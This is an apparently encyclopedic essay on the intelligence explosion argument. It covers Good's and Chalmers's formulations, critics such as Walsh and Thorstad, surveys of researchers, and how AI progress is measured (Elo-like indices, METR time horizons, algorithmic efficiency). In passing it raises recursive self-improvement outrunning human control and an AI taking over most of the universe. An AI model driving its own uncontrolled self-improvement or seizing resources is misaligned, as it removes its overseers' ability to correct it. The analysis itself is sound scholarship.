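# The intelligence explosion argument and the question of a human-level tipping point

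## What is the argument that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI systems, each improvement helps to make the next, and capability grows faster and faster until it is far beyond the human level. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) of Oxford University uses that term very broadly. It covers loops in which people do anything from almost all the work to none of it, and in which gains explode, only speed up research by some multiple, or die out. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without an intelligence explosion. The intelligence explosion argument is that the loop will lead to an explosion once there is human-level AI, meaning a system that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, including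 AI research.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design "even better machines". Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes both the proviso and the forecast.

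Writers usually cite two other early statements alongside Good's. Ulam (1958), in his obituary of the mathematician, *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about technological progress accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, forecast in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

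The word "singularity" has caused confusion ever since. In mathematics, it is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, as 1/(1 − t) does when t approaches 1. Exponential growth, such as 2 to the power t, gets very large but is finite at every date. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose objections recur in much of the later debate, begins *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) by pointing out that many people who predict a "technological singularity" argue only for exponential growth. "Intelligence explosion" is the safer term because it leaves open whether anything goes to infinity.

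### Chalmers's three premises

Good's passage is a few sentences long and runs several claims together. The philosopher David Chalmers separated them in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, using three labels. Plain "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

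1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than most believers in an explosion expect. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, or a decision not to proceed. The definition is deliberately narrow because the conclusion would be close to empty if every possible obstacle counted as a defeater.

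Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and in much less time. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised if it came within three decades.

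The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls extendible methods, ways of making intelligence that people can easily improve. Human reproduction makes human-level minds but is not extendible, because people can't make their children more intelligent by reproducing better. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because improving it makes the copy of a brain more accurate, not necessarily more intelligent. But people nearly always find ways to improve the ordinary programs and learning algorithms they make, so a human-level system built in one of these ways should have a better successor fairly soon.

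This step does not rely on Good's reasoning, because the people who built the machine can improve it. An average person could not do the work of an AI laboratory, and a machine that only just meets Chalmers's definition of AI might not be able to either. Good's loop enters with the third premise, which starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone. The claim that human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion therefore combines a prediction that ordinary engineering will take the machine from the level of the average human past that of the best human with the claim that Good's loop will drive further improvement from there.

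In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines and humans will probably be "roughly matched" only briefly, after which people will be unable to compete. He based this on Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years. If human-level machines double in speed every two years, then after fourteen years they will have doubled seven times and will think more than a hundred times as fast as people. Better software could shorten the period of rough parity further.

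That calculation doesn't depend on self-improvement, since human engineers had kept Moore's law going for decades. It also predicts only a gain in speed. Chalmers does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence, so by his standard a human-level mind running a hundred times faster is still not AI+. Bostrom discussed the self-improvement loop separately and with much less confidence. He saw no clear way to predict whether machines would design smarter successors in ever shorter times or AI research would reach diminishing returns after the easy discoveries.

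### Where the extrapolation happens

The argument depends mainly on the amplification premise, which Chalmers sets out as a mathematical induction, a proof that goes from each step to the next. AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its creator, which may be a human being, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. For every later generation, AIₙ₊₁ is a system that AIₙ creates and that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. If every AIₙ produces an AIₙ₊₁, intelligence rises by at least δ with each generation and eventually reaches the level of AI++.

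The induction requires every AIₙ to produce an AIₙ₊₁. Good's inference addresses the first step, from AI₁ to AI₂. Suppose AI₁ is the best machine that people can design. It is more intelligent than people, which makes it a better designer. It can therefore design a machine better than the best that people can design, and so better than itself. This inference is persuasive if greater intelligence does make for better design, but it shows only that the new machine is better by some amount. The induction requires an improvement of δ at this step and every later one.

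Chalmers fills the gap with the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption, and perhaps the most promising one for an opponent to challenge. Without it, every generation could design a more intelligent one, as in Good's reasoning, and there might still be no explosion. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

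Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for some type of system for, say, a hundred generations, as long as a hundred steps of size δ add up to superintelligence. This is a considerably weaker assumption, but it is still an extrapolation, because humans were the only designers anyone could observe in 2010 and the thesis concerns designers that did not yet exist. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing was fairly close to an average person in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This comparison suggests that small differences in talent can have large effects, but it doesn't measure how much more intelligent a designer's next design would be, which the induction depends on.

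"Ever faster" is an additional claim about time. A series that gains 10% per generation, with one generation a year, grows exponentially at a steady 10% a year. For the yearly rate to rise, each generation must either bring a larger percentage gain or take less time. Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, which would shorten the generations. He quotes the purest version of this argument from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves human-level computer programs. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. An infinite number of doublings would therefore take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

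The infinity need not be taken literally. Chalmers notes that physics rules it out, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite; the usual view is that such a model fits for a while and then fails. His own analysis shows that the generation time must shrink towards zero for growth to reach a mathematical singularity, a condition that earlier models had left implicit. If the generation time is fixed, growth cannot reach a singularity no matter how quickly the improvements grow. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time can shrink no further.

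### What has to be true

Taken together, these steps rest on five assumptions.

1. Intelligence is a quantity, something a system can have more or less of and that can grow. Chalmers admits that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one, so the scale has to agree reasonably well with ordinary judgements of who or what is more intelligent. He also gives a version that avoids the word. It is enough if some ability, for example programming, rises in step with the ability to build systems that have it, and if other abilities that people care about rise along with it.
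2. Machines can have more of it than people do.
3. The human level is high enough to start the loop. If there is a tipping point, a level below which self-improvement fades out and above which it sustains itself, then people, or the machines people can build, must be above it. Chalmers remarks that the loop could in principle start lower, from a system far less intelligent than a person that was nevertheless able to improve itself.
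4. The loop gains strength, or at the least does not lose it, from one generation to the next. This is the proportionality thesis, together with the claim that the turns get shorter.
5. No ceiling is near. The laws of physics presumably impose one somewhere. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to it.

An opponent has to refute only one of these assumptions, but showing that it isn't strictly true may not be enough. A ceiling a thousand times above the human level would falsify "no limit", but everything that worries or excites people about the idea could still happen. The same is true if gains shrink slowly. Much of the disagreement is about the degree to which each assumption holds.

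Even if all five hold, the explosion will happen only if someone starts it and nobody stops it. Chalmers thought this was the most likely point of failure. Most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, though he expected energy to last for many generations of machines. He gave more weight to motives, because people may decline to build the systems or may forbid them, and a superhuman machine may see that creating its successor is not in its interest.

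### What Walsh denies and what he grants

In his 2016 paper, Walsh predicted superhuman machine intelligence within 30 or 40 years and said many of his colleagues expected the same. But he thinks runaway growth is improbable, though he does not claim to have shown it impossible. In runaway growth, a machine redesigns itself, its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, and it quickly exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Walsh suggests that machines might instead reach superhuman levels because people "program much of this painfully ourselves", and that the effects on the economy and society might then be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists expect.

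Walsh raises six objections: speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent, nothing about the human level makes it a tipping point, being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it, each improvement may bring less than the one before, intelligence may have inherent limits, and some computational problems are too hard even for machines whose power grows exponentially.

In Chalmers's terms, Walsh accepts AI and AI+ but disputes the step from AI+ to AI++. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the same step. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level, but he criticizes the assumed rate of growth. He points out that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, so exponential growth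 does not by itself guarantee what people would call an explosion. In one of Bostrom's 2014 models, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad argues that claims of such rapid growth need correspondingly strong evidence, and that suggestive considerations do not provide it.

Chalmers and Walsh disagree less than they appear to. Chalmers's conclusion allows decades for the move from AI+ to AI++, and Walsh's conclusion rules out an exponential runaway. Both are consistent with slow, steady progress that reaches superintelligence forty years after machines overtake people. They disagree about whether most of that progress would happen quickly and drive itself, which is the claim that makes the subject urgent.

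### Who holds which view now

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey to ask AI researchers about the argument. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, though each question went to only some of them. One question described a feedback loop in which AI systems would do nearly all research and development, their improvements would speed up further progress, and technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent chose "even chance" (41% to 60%) for how likely this argument was to be broadly correct.

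Respondents to the same survey also considered what would follow if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter condition than human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chances that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Researchers in 2023 thus mostly expected machines to become vastly better than people eventually, but mostly did not expect it to happen fast, which is closer to Walsh's view than to Good's. The medians had hardly changed since 2016. They also predate the AI systems of the past three years, so they are weak evidence about opinion at the end of 2026.

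In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed a much smaller group of 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven were current or former scientists at the leading AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural consequence of this automation, though they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

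These numbers do not generalize to the whole profession. The interviewers invited 182 people, finding some through papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, so they probably reached people who already took the subject seriously. The definition they gave participants also included a tipping point, describing a process that sustains itself without people "past a certain point". Using that definition in an hour-long interview did not mean that participants agreed such a point exists.

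Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, writes that AI companies often claim in public to be on track for recursive self-improvement. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that a start-up named Recursive has made self-improving superintelligence its whole business. He also cites Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

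*When AI Builds Itself*, a 2026 Anthropic post by Favaro and Clark, is more restrained about the consequences. In a passage Conitzer quotes, they write that recursive improvement alone does not imply an immediate change in industry, society or markets. Elections would still be held on their constitutional dates, and learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades. For most people, such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change, even if work in the laboratory went as fast as its computers allowed. Conitzer reads this as a fairly modest picture of where recursive improvement leads, and notes that the post also encourages work on ways to slow or pause the technology.

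A company can announce recursive self-improvement without announcing an intelligence explosion. In Ord's wide sense, the loop already exists, because AI systems help write the code of new AI systems and people do the rest. Walsh could accept that. Conitzer ran into the same ambiguity in October 2026 at an event held by the safety organisation FAR.AI, where he joined a working group asked to list the conditions under which starting the loop would make sense. The members soon found that they had to settle what they meant by the loop. Their conditions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer explains this range by saying that the members had been picturing quite different outcomes.

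## Is intelligence a single quantity that can grow exponentially?

The intelligence explosion argument treats intelligence as a quantity that can double repeatedly. Critics raise two objections. The first is that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds cannot be ranked in a single order from least to most intelligent. The second is that even if minds could be ranked, a claim of exponential growth also requires a measure of how much more intelligent one is than another. Two people can agree on which of two machines is more intelligent and still disagree about how much more.

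### Many dimensions or one

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and that each can be strong or weak independently of the others. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expects engineers to build many specialized minds rather than one that is best at everything, because improving a design in one respect usually makes it worse in another.

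Kelly's argument depends heavily on trade-offs between abilities. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, a machine that beat people on every one would be more intelligent however the dimensions were weighted. Trade-offs are strictest when resources are fixed. A present-day phone calculates faster, stores more and takes sharper pictures than the separate devices of 1995 did, because better chips improved all three. Kelly's examples show that a mind can be strong in one ability and weak in another, but they don't show that a designer with growing resources has to choose between abilities.

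In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize a popular picture that ranks species on a single scale of intelligence, with AI soon to be far above people. They write that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on one dimension. They also think it is the wrong property to study, because the effects of AI depend on power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people gained most of their power from knowledge and tools, since modern humans differ little biologically from ancient ones yet can alter the planet's climate.

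A defender of the explosion argument could accept this and restate the argument in terms of power, since the ability to carry out AI research is one kind of power. But they could not then infer that a much more intelligent machine will be able to do much more, because what a machine can do also depends on equipment, data and permission.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for machines, separates intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar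 game, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning, which is a quantity, but he argues that it cannot be measured without first choosing a range of tasks. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to jump well, so athletic ability is general in a way, but the human body can cope with only a tiny part of the environments in the universe. His definition also makes evidence for an explosion harder to collect, because a higher test score alone does not show whether a system learns more efficiently or just had more training data.

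### Legg and Hutter's single number

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter showed that a formal definition can cover every possible task and still give one number. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they begin with an informal definition, on which an agent is more intelligent the better it reaches its goals across many different kinds of surroundings. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

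Here π is the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. An environment μ is a program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. E contains every environment that a computer could run and in which the total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

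The formula is a counterexample to the claim that no single scale could cover abilities as different as a squirrel's and a calculator's. It gives every agent a score in every environment, and the weighted sum of those scores ranks all agents. But the ranking depends on the weights, which are set by K, the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. That length depends on the programming language, and no language is the natural choice. Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this makes the measure entirely subjective, because a perverse choice of language can reverse which agents count as intelligent. K also can't be computed in general, so anyone who applies the measure has to approximate it.

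Legg and Hutter's scale makes intelligence a single quantity, Υ, but one with an upper limit. The weights add up to no more than 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so Υ can never exceed 1. An agent that scores 0.6, for example, cannot double its score. Intelligence in this sense therefore cannot grow exponentially for long, whatever machines turn out to be capable of.

### Scores that rise together

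Being able to define a sum of abilities does not show that the abilities are correlated in practice. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain the pattern. Factor analysis, which grew out of his work, is a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that would reproduce the correlations between tests. In people, the largest factor typically accounts for somewhat under half of the variance (the total spread of scores) on a varied set of tests.

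Language models show the same pattern more strongly. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in performance and correlated moderately (0.49) with model size. Many entries on such leaderboards are retrained versions of a few base models, so the sample contains fewer independent models than its size suggests. The range of ability in the sample also matters, because a mixture of very weak and very strong models will show a large common factor, just as height would seem to explain most athletic differences in a group of toddlers and adults.

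In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors described the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The number of factors researchers find depends partly on which models and tests they include, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Both found that models differ along far fewer dimensions than there are tests.

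A common factor does not prove a single underlying ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1916 with a model in which no general ability exists. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent components and each test uses 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 components, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, and factor analysis will produce a general factor. Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed another mechanism, mutualism, in which abilities that start out independent help one another develop. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

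For language models, spending alone could explain why scores rise together, since developers with more computing power and data can train a model that is better at nearly everything. The explosion argument requires only that abilities keep rising together, whether or not they have a single cause. But the evidence that they do comes from models that people improved by scaling up training on very broad data. A system that improved itself by practising one kind of task could break the correlation, and past leaderboard results wouldn't help anyone predict that.

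### What an order leaves open

Even if everyone accepted a ranking of intelligence, it would be an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the things ranked. Exponential growth needs a cardinal scale, on which the size of a step also has meaning. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, is ordinal. It puts talc at 1, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10 because each mineral scratches the ones below it. Measured directly, diamond is several times as hard as corundum, although they are only one point apart on the Mohs scale.

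Walsh makes the same point about intelligence with logarithms. If a series of machines has intelligence 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the growth is exponential. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines have intelligence 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the growth is linear. Both scales rank the machines in the same order, and nothing about the machines determines which scale is correct. Walsh calls this a quibble, and for the rest of his paper he supposes, much as Chalmers does, that some appropriate and reasonable scale exists.

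In chess, the rate at which a player improves depends on the scale used to measure it. Elo ratings are based on players' results against one another, and a lead of D points corresponds to odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, counting a draw as half a win. If a player starts level with an opponent and gains 400 points every decade while the opponent stays the same, the player's rating rises linearly, but their odds against that opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each decade.

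| Decades of improvement | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line. The odds multiply by ten each decade, which is exponential growth of about 26% a year. The share of points won appears to be approaching a ceiling, since it rises 41 percentage points in the first decade and less than one in the third. All three columns describe the same player, so whether the player's ability is growing exponentially depends on what we want to know. A gambler would look at the odds, and a tournament organizer would look at the share of points.

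The same choice comes up for machines that have to be reliable. Tom Cunningham surveys possible scales in *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, 2026), a note published by a non-profit that tests AI systems. One scale counts "nines of reliability", so a success rate of 90% has one nine, 99% has two and 99.9% has three. Cunningham notes that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, although both are gains of five points. Measured in nines, the chess player in the table improves steadily and never approaches a limit.

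Changing the scale cannot change the date of any event. If a machine will be able to replace a research department in eighteen months, that is true whether its progress is plotted as a curve or a straight line. Logarithms also do not flatten every kind of growth. The logarithm of 1/(1 − t) still goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Walsh's remark therefore affects claims of exponential growth but not claims of a mathematical singularity, unless the new scale has a maximum, as Legg and Hutter's does.

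### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most charts of AI progress use one of two scales. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It allows comparisons between old and new models, which have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks because one that is hard for a new model would have given every old model a score near zero.

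The method assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above it scores 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. The method then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to reproducing all the published scores. It can still compare models with no test in common through other models that share tests with each.

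This is close to the Elo system, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The odds that correspond to a score are e^(α(C − D)), so each equal step in C multiplies the odds by the same factor. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth in the odds, and isn't evidence against exponential progress.

The index cannot show that one model is some percentage more capable than another, because its zero point is arbitrary. Epoch originally put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and later changed the scale so that the same model scored 150. A difference of 10% on one version would be a different percentage on the other. The ratio between two gains, however, is the same on both versions. If the best models gained twice as many points last year as the year before on one version, they also did on the other.

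Even the index's steps depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and slope. If real benchmarks follow other curves, some parts of the index are stretched and others squeezed. Researchers also design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the benchmarks change as the models do. A bend in the index is evidence that progress has sped up, but it needs confirmation from a measure built differently.

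### How METR's time horizon works

METR's time horizon rates AI systems in units that are easy to understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating a system by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they typically take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. It is not how long the system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

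To build the scale, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the version with 228 tasks uses an expert's value for the 29% of tasks without usable timings. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, usually several times each. For each system, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success p on a task of length t. In the variant that Nguyen and Fithian take as their baseline, the formula is:

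log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t.

The number α is the system's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). Each increase of β in ability therefore doubles the horizon. GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Raising its ability by 2β would extend that to about 16 minutes, and raising it by 6β would extend it to over 4 hours.

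Nguyen and Fithian plotted estimates of ability for 26 AI systems and found that, after rescaling, the points fell almost exactly where METR's horizons lie on a logarithmic chart. The same progress is therefore exponential when measured in hours and linear when measured in ability, and neither description has more evidence behind it. The regular doubling of the horizons is still a real finding, because METR doesn't use release dates to estimate them. Among models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a fixed date.

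However, equal multiples of the time horizon can represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used a flexible curve instead, which predicted results on unseen tasks better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for an AI system than tasks that take three minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

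The data also suggest that ability has more than one dimension. If success depended only on a task's length and the system's ability, as the baseline model assumes, about 60% of sets of repeated attempts by one system at one task would have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length are evidently difficult in different ways, so a single number for a system does not capture which ones it can do.

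The differences are much greater between fields. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), that horizons are fairly similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual tasks on a computer. He estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"* expresses doubt that every kind of difficulty, such as that of discovering the laws of electromagnetism, can sensibly be measured in common units of time. This objection is hard to test, but it matters for any attempt to extend the scale from programming to new science.

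Kwa also mentions a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite time horizon, since no task a person could finish would be too long for it. The horizon would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. But the system's ability would still be finite when the horizon became infinite, so a mathematical singularity on METR's chart would mean that human working time had stopped being a useful unit, not that an intelligence explosion had occurred. Forecasts depend heavily on how this faster-than-exponential growth is assumed to happen. Kwa reports that in one model, changing the one parameter that controls it moves the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

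The measurements are also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. These models had solved too many of the hardest tasks for METR to find their limits. Alexander Barry's note for METR, *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reports that correcting one statistical mistake reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours with its 228-task set as unreliable. Such errors matter little to a trend that runs from seconds to hours, but they can easily hide or mimic a change in the trend at its last few points, where an acceleration would first appear.

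### Leaving intelligence out of the argument

Defenders of the explosion argument can avoid many of these problems by measuring something other than intelligence. Chalmers already allowed the argument to use any ability that rises in step with the ability to create systems that have it. Economists who model the feedback loop usually choose algorithmic efficiency, which has natural units. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the same result takes half the computation. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on its original training task fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

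"Exponential" has a clear meaning when applied to the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Walsh's point about logarithms does not undermine this, because halving that computation is a real change however it is plotted. The remaining disagreement is about which of several measurable quantities to use, since the growth rate depends on the level of capability one fixes. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in the main phase of training improved by 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest.

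Capability is still part of the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a chain in which a higher score on the Epoch index yields more research labour, more labour yields more total research effort, and more effort yields a higher score. The index's arbitrary units cancel out if the calculation begins and ends with something else. Suppose that a 10% gain in efficiency adds 1 point to a model's score, and that each point lets the model do 6% more research. If the index is relabelled so that the same improvement counts as 5 points, each point adds only about 1.2% to research, and a 10% gain in efficiency still leads to 6% more research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the percentage responses along it, and for the same reason the product does not depend on how the capability in the middle is measured.

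So the argument for runaway growth in efficiency does not depend on an agreed scale of intelligence. Ord warns that this conclusion differs from Good's. In these models, the amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency. If efficiency doubles ten times while the number of chips stays the same, a company can run 1,024 times as many copies of its AI researcher, but each copy may be no more intelligent than the first. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that helped more. But he says these models have an important gap, because they do not describe how intelligence itself would grow.

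A thousand competent researchers might together do what one genius could, or some discoveries might be beyond any number of them. It is equally unclear whether greater speed could make up for lesser ability. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could accelerate while capabilities did not, for example if there were a hard limit on what models can do. Anyone who argues that machines will become vastly more *intelligent*, and not just cheaper and more numerous, must still say what that means and how to recognize it.

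### Narrow skills and broad ones

Uneven ability creates a similar gap, because the feedback loop requires only the skills that help to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capabilities into narrow ones, which contribute to better algorithms, and broad ones, which contribute to the wider economy. Whether efficiency can accelerate by itself depends on the narrow capabilities and not the broad ones. AI systems could in principle become far better at designing AI systems, at an accelerating rate, while remaining about as useful to a hospital or a court as before.

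Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each gain in efficiency improves them and whether that effect is shrinking. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes half as long as the one before but improves broad capabilities by half as much. Efficiency then grows faster and faster while broad capabilities improve at a constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if ordinary scaling were enough for AI to surpass people at optimizing algorithms but a shortage of data held back its other practical skills. They find it plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems, though they acknowledge that dividing skills so cleanly is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration might extend to much of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and could eventually spread to other work.

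*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on public models in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

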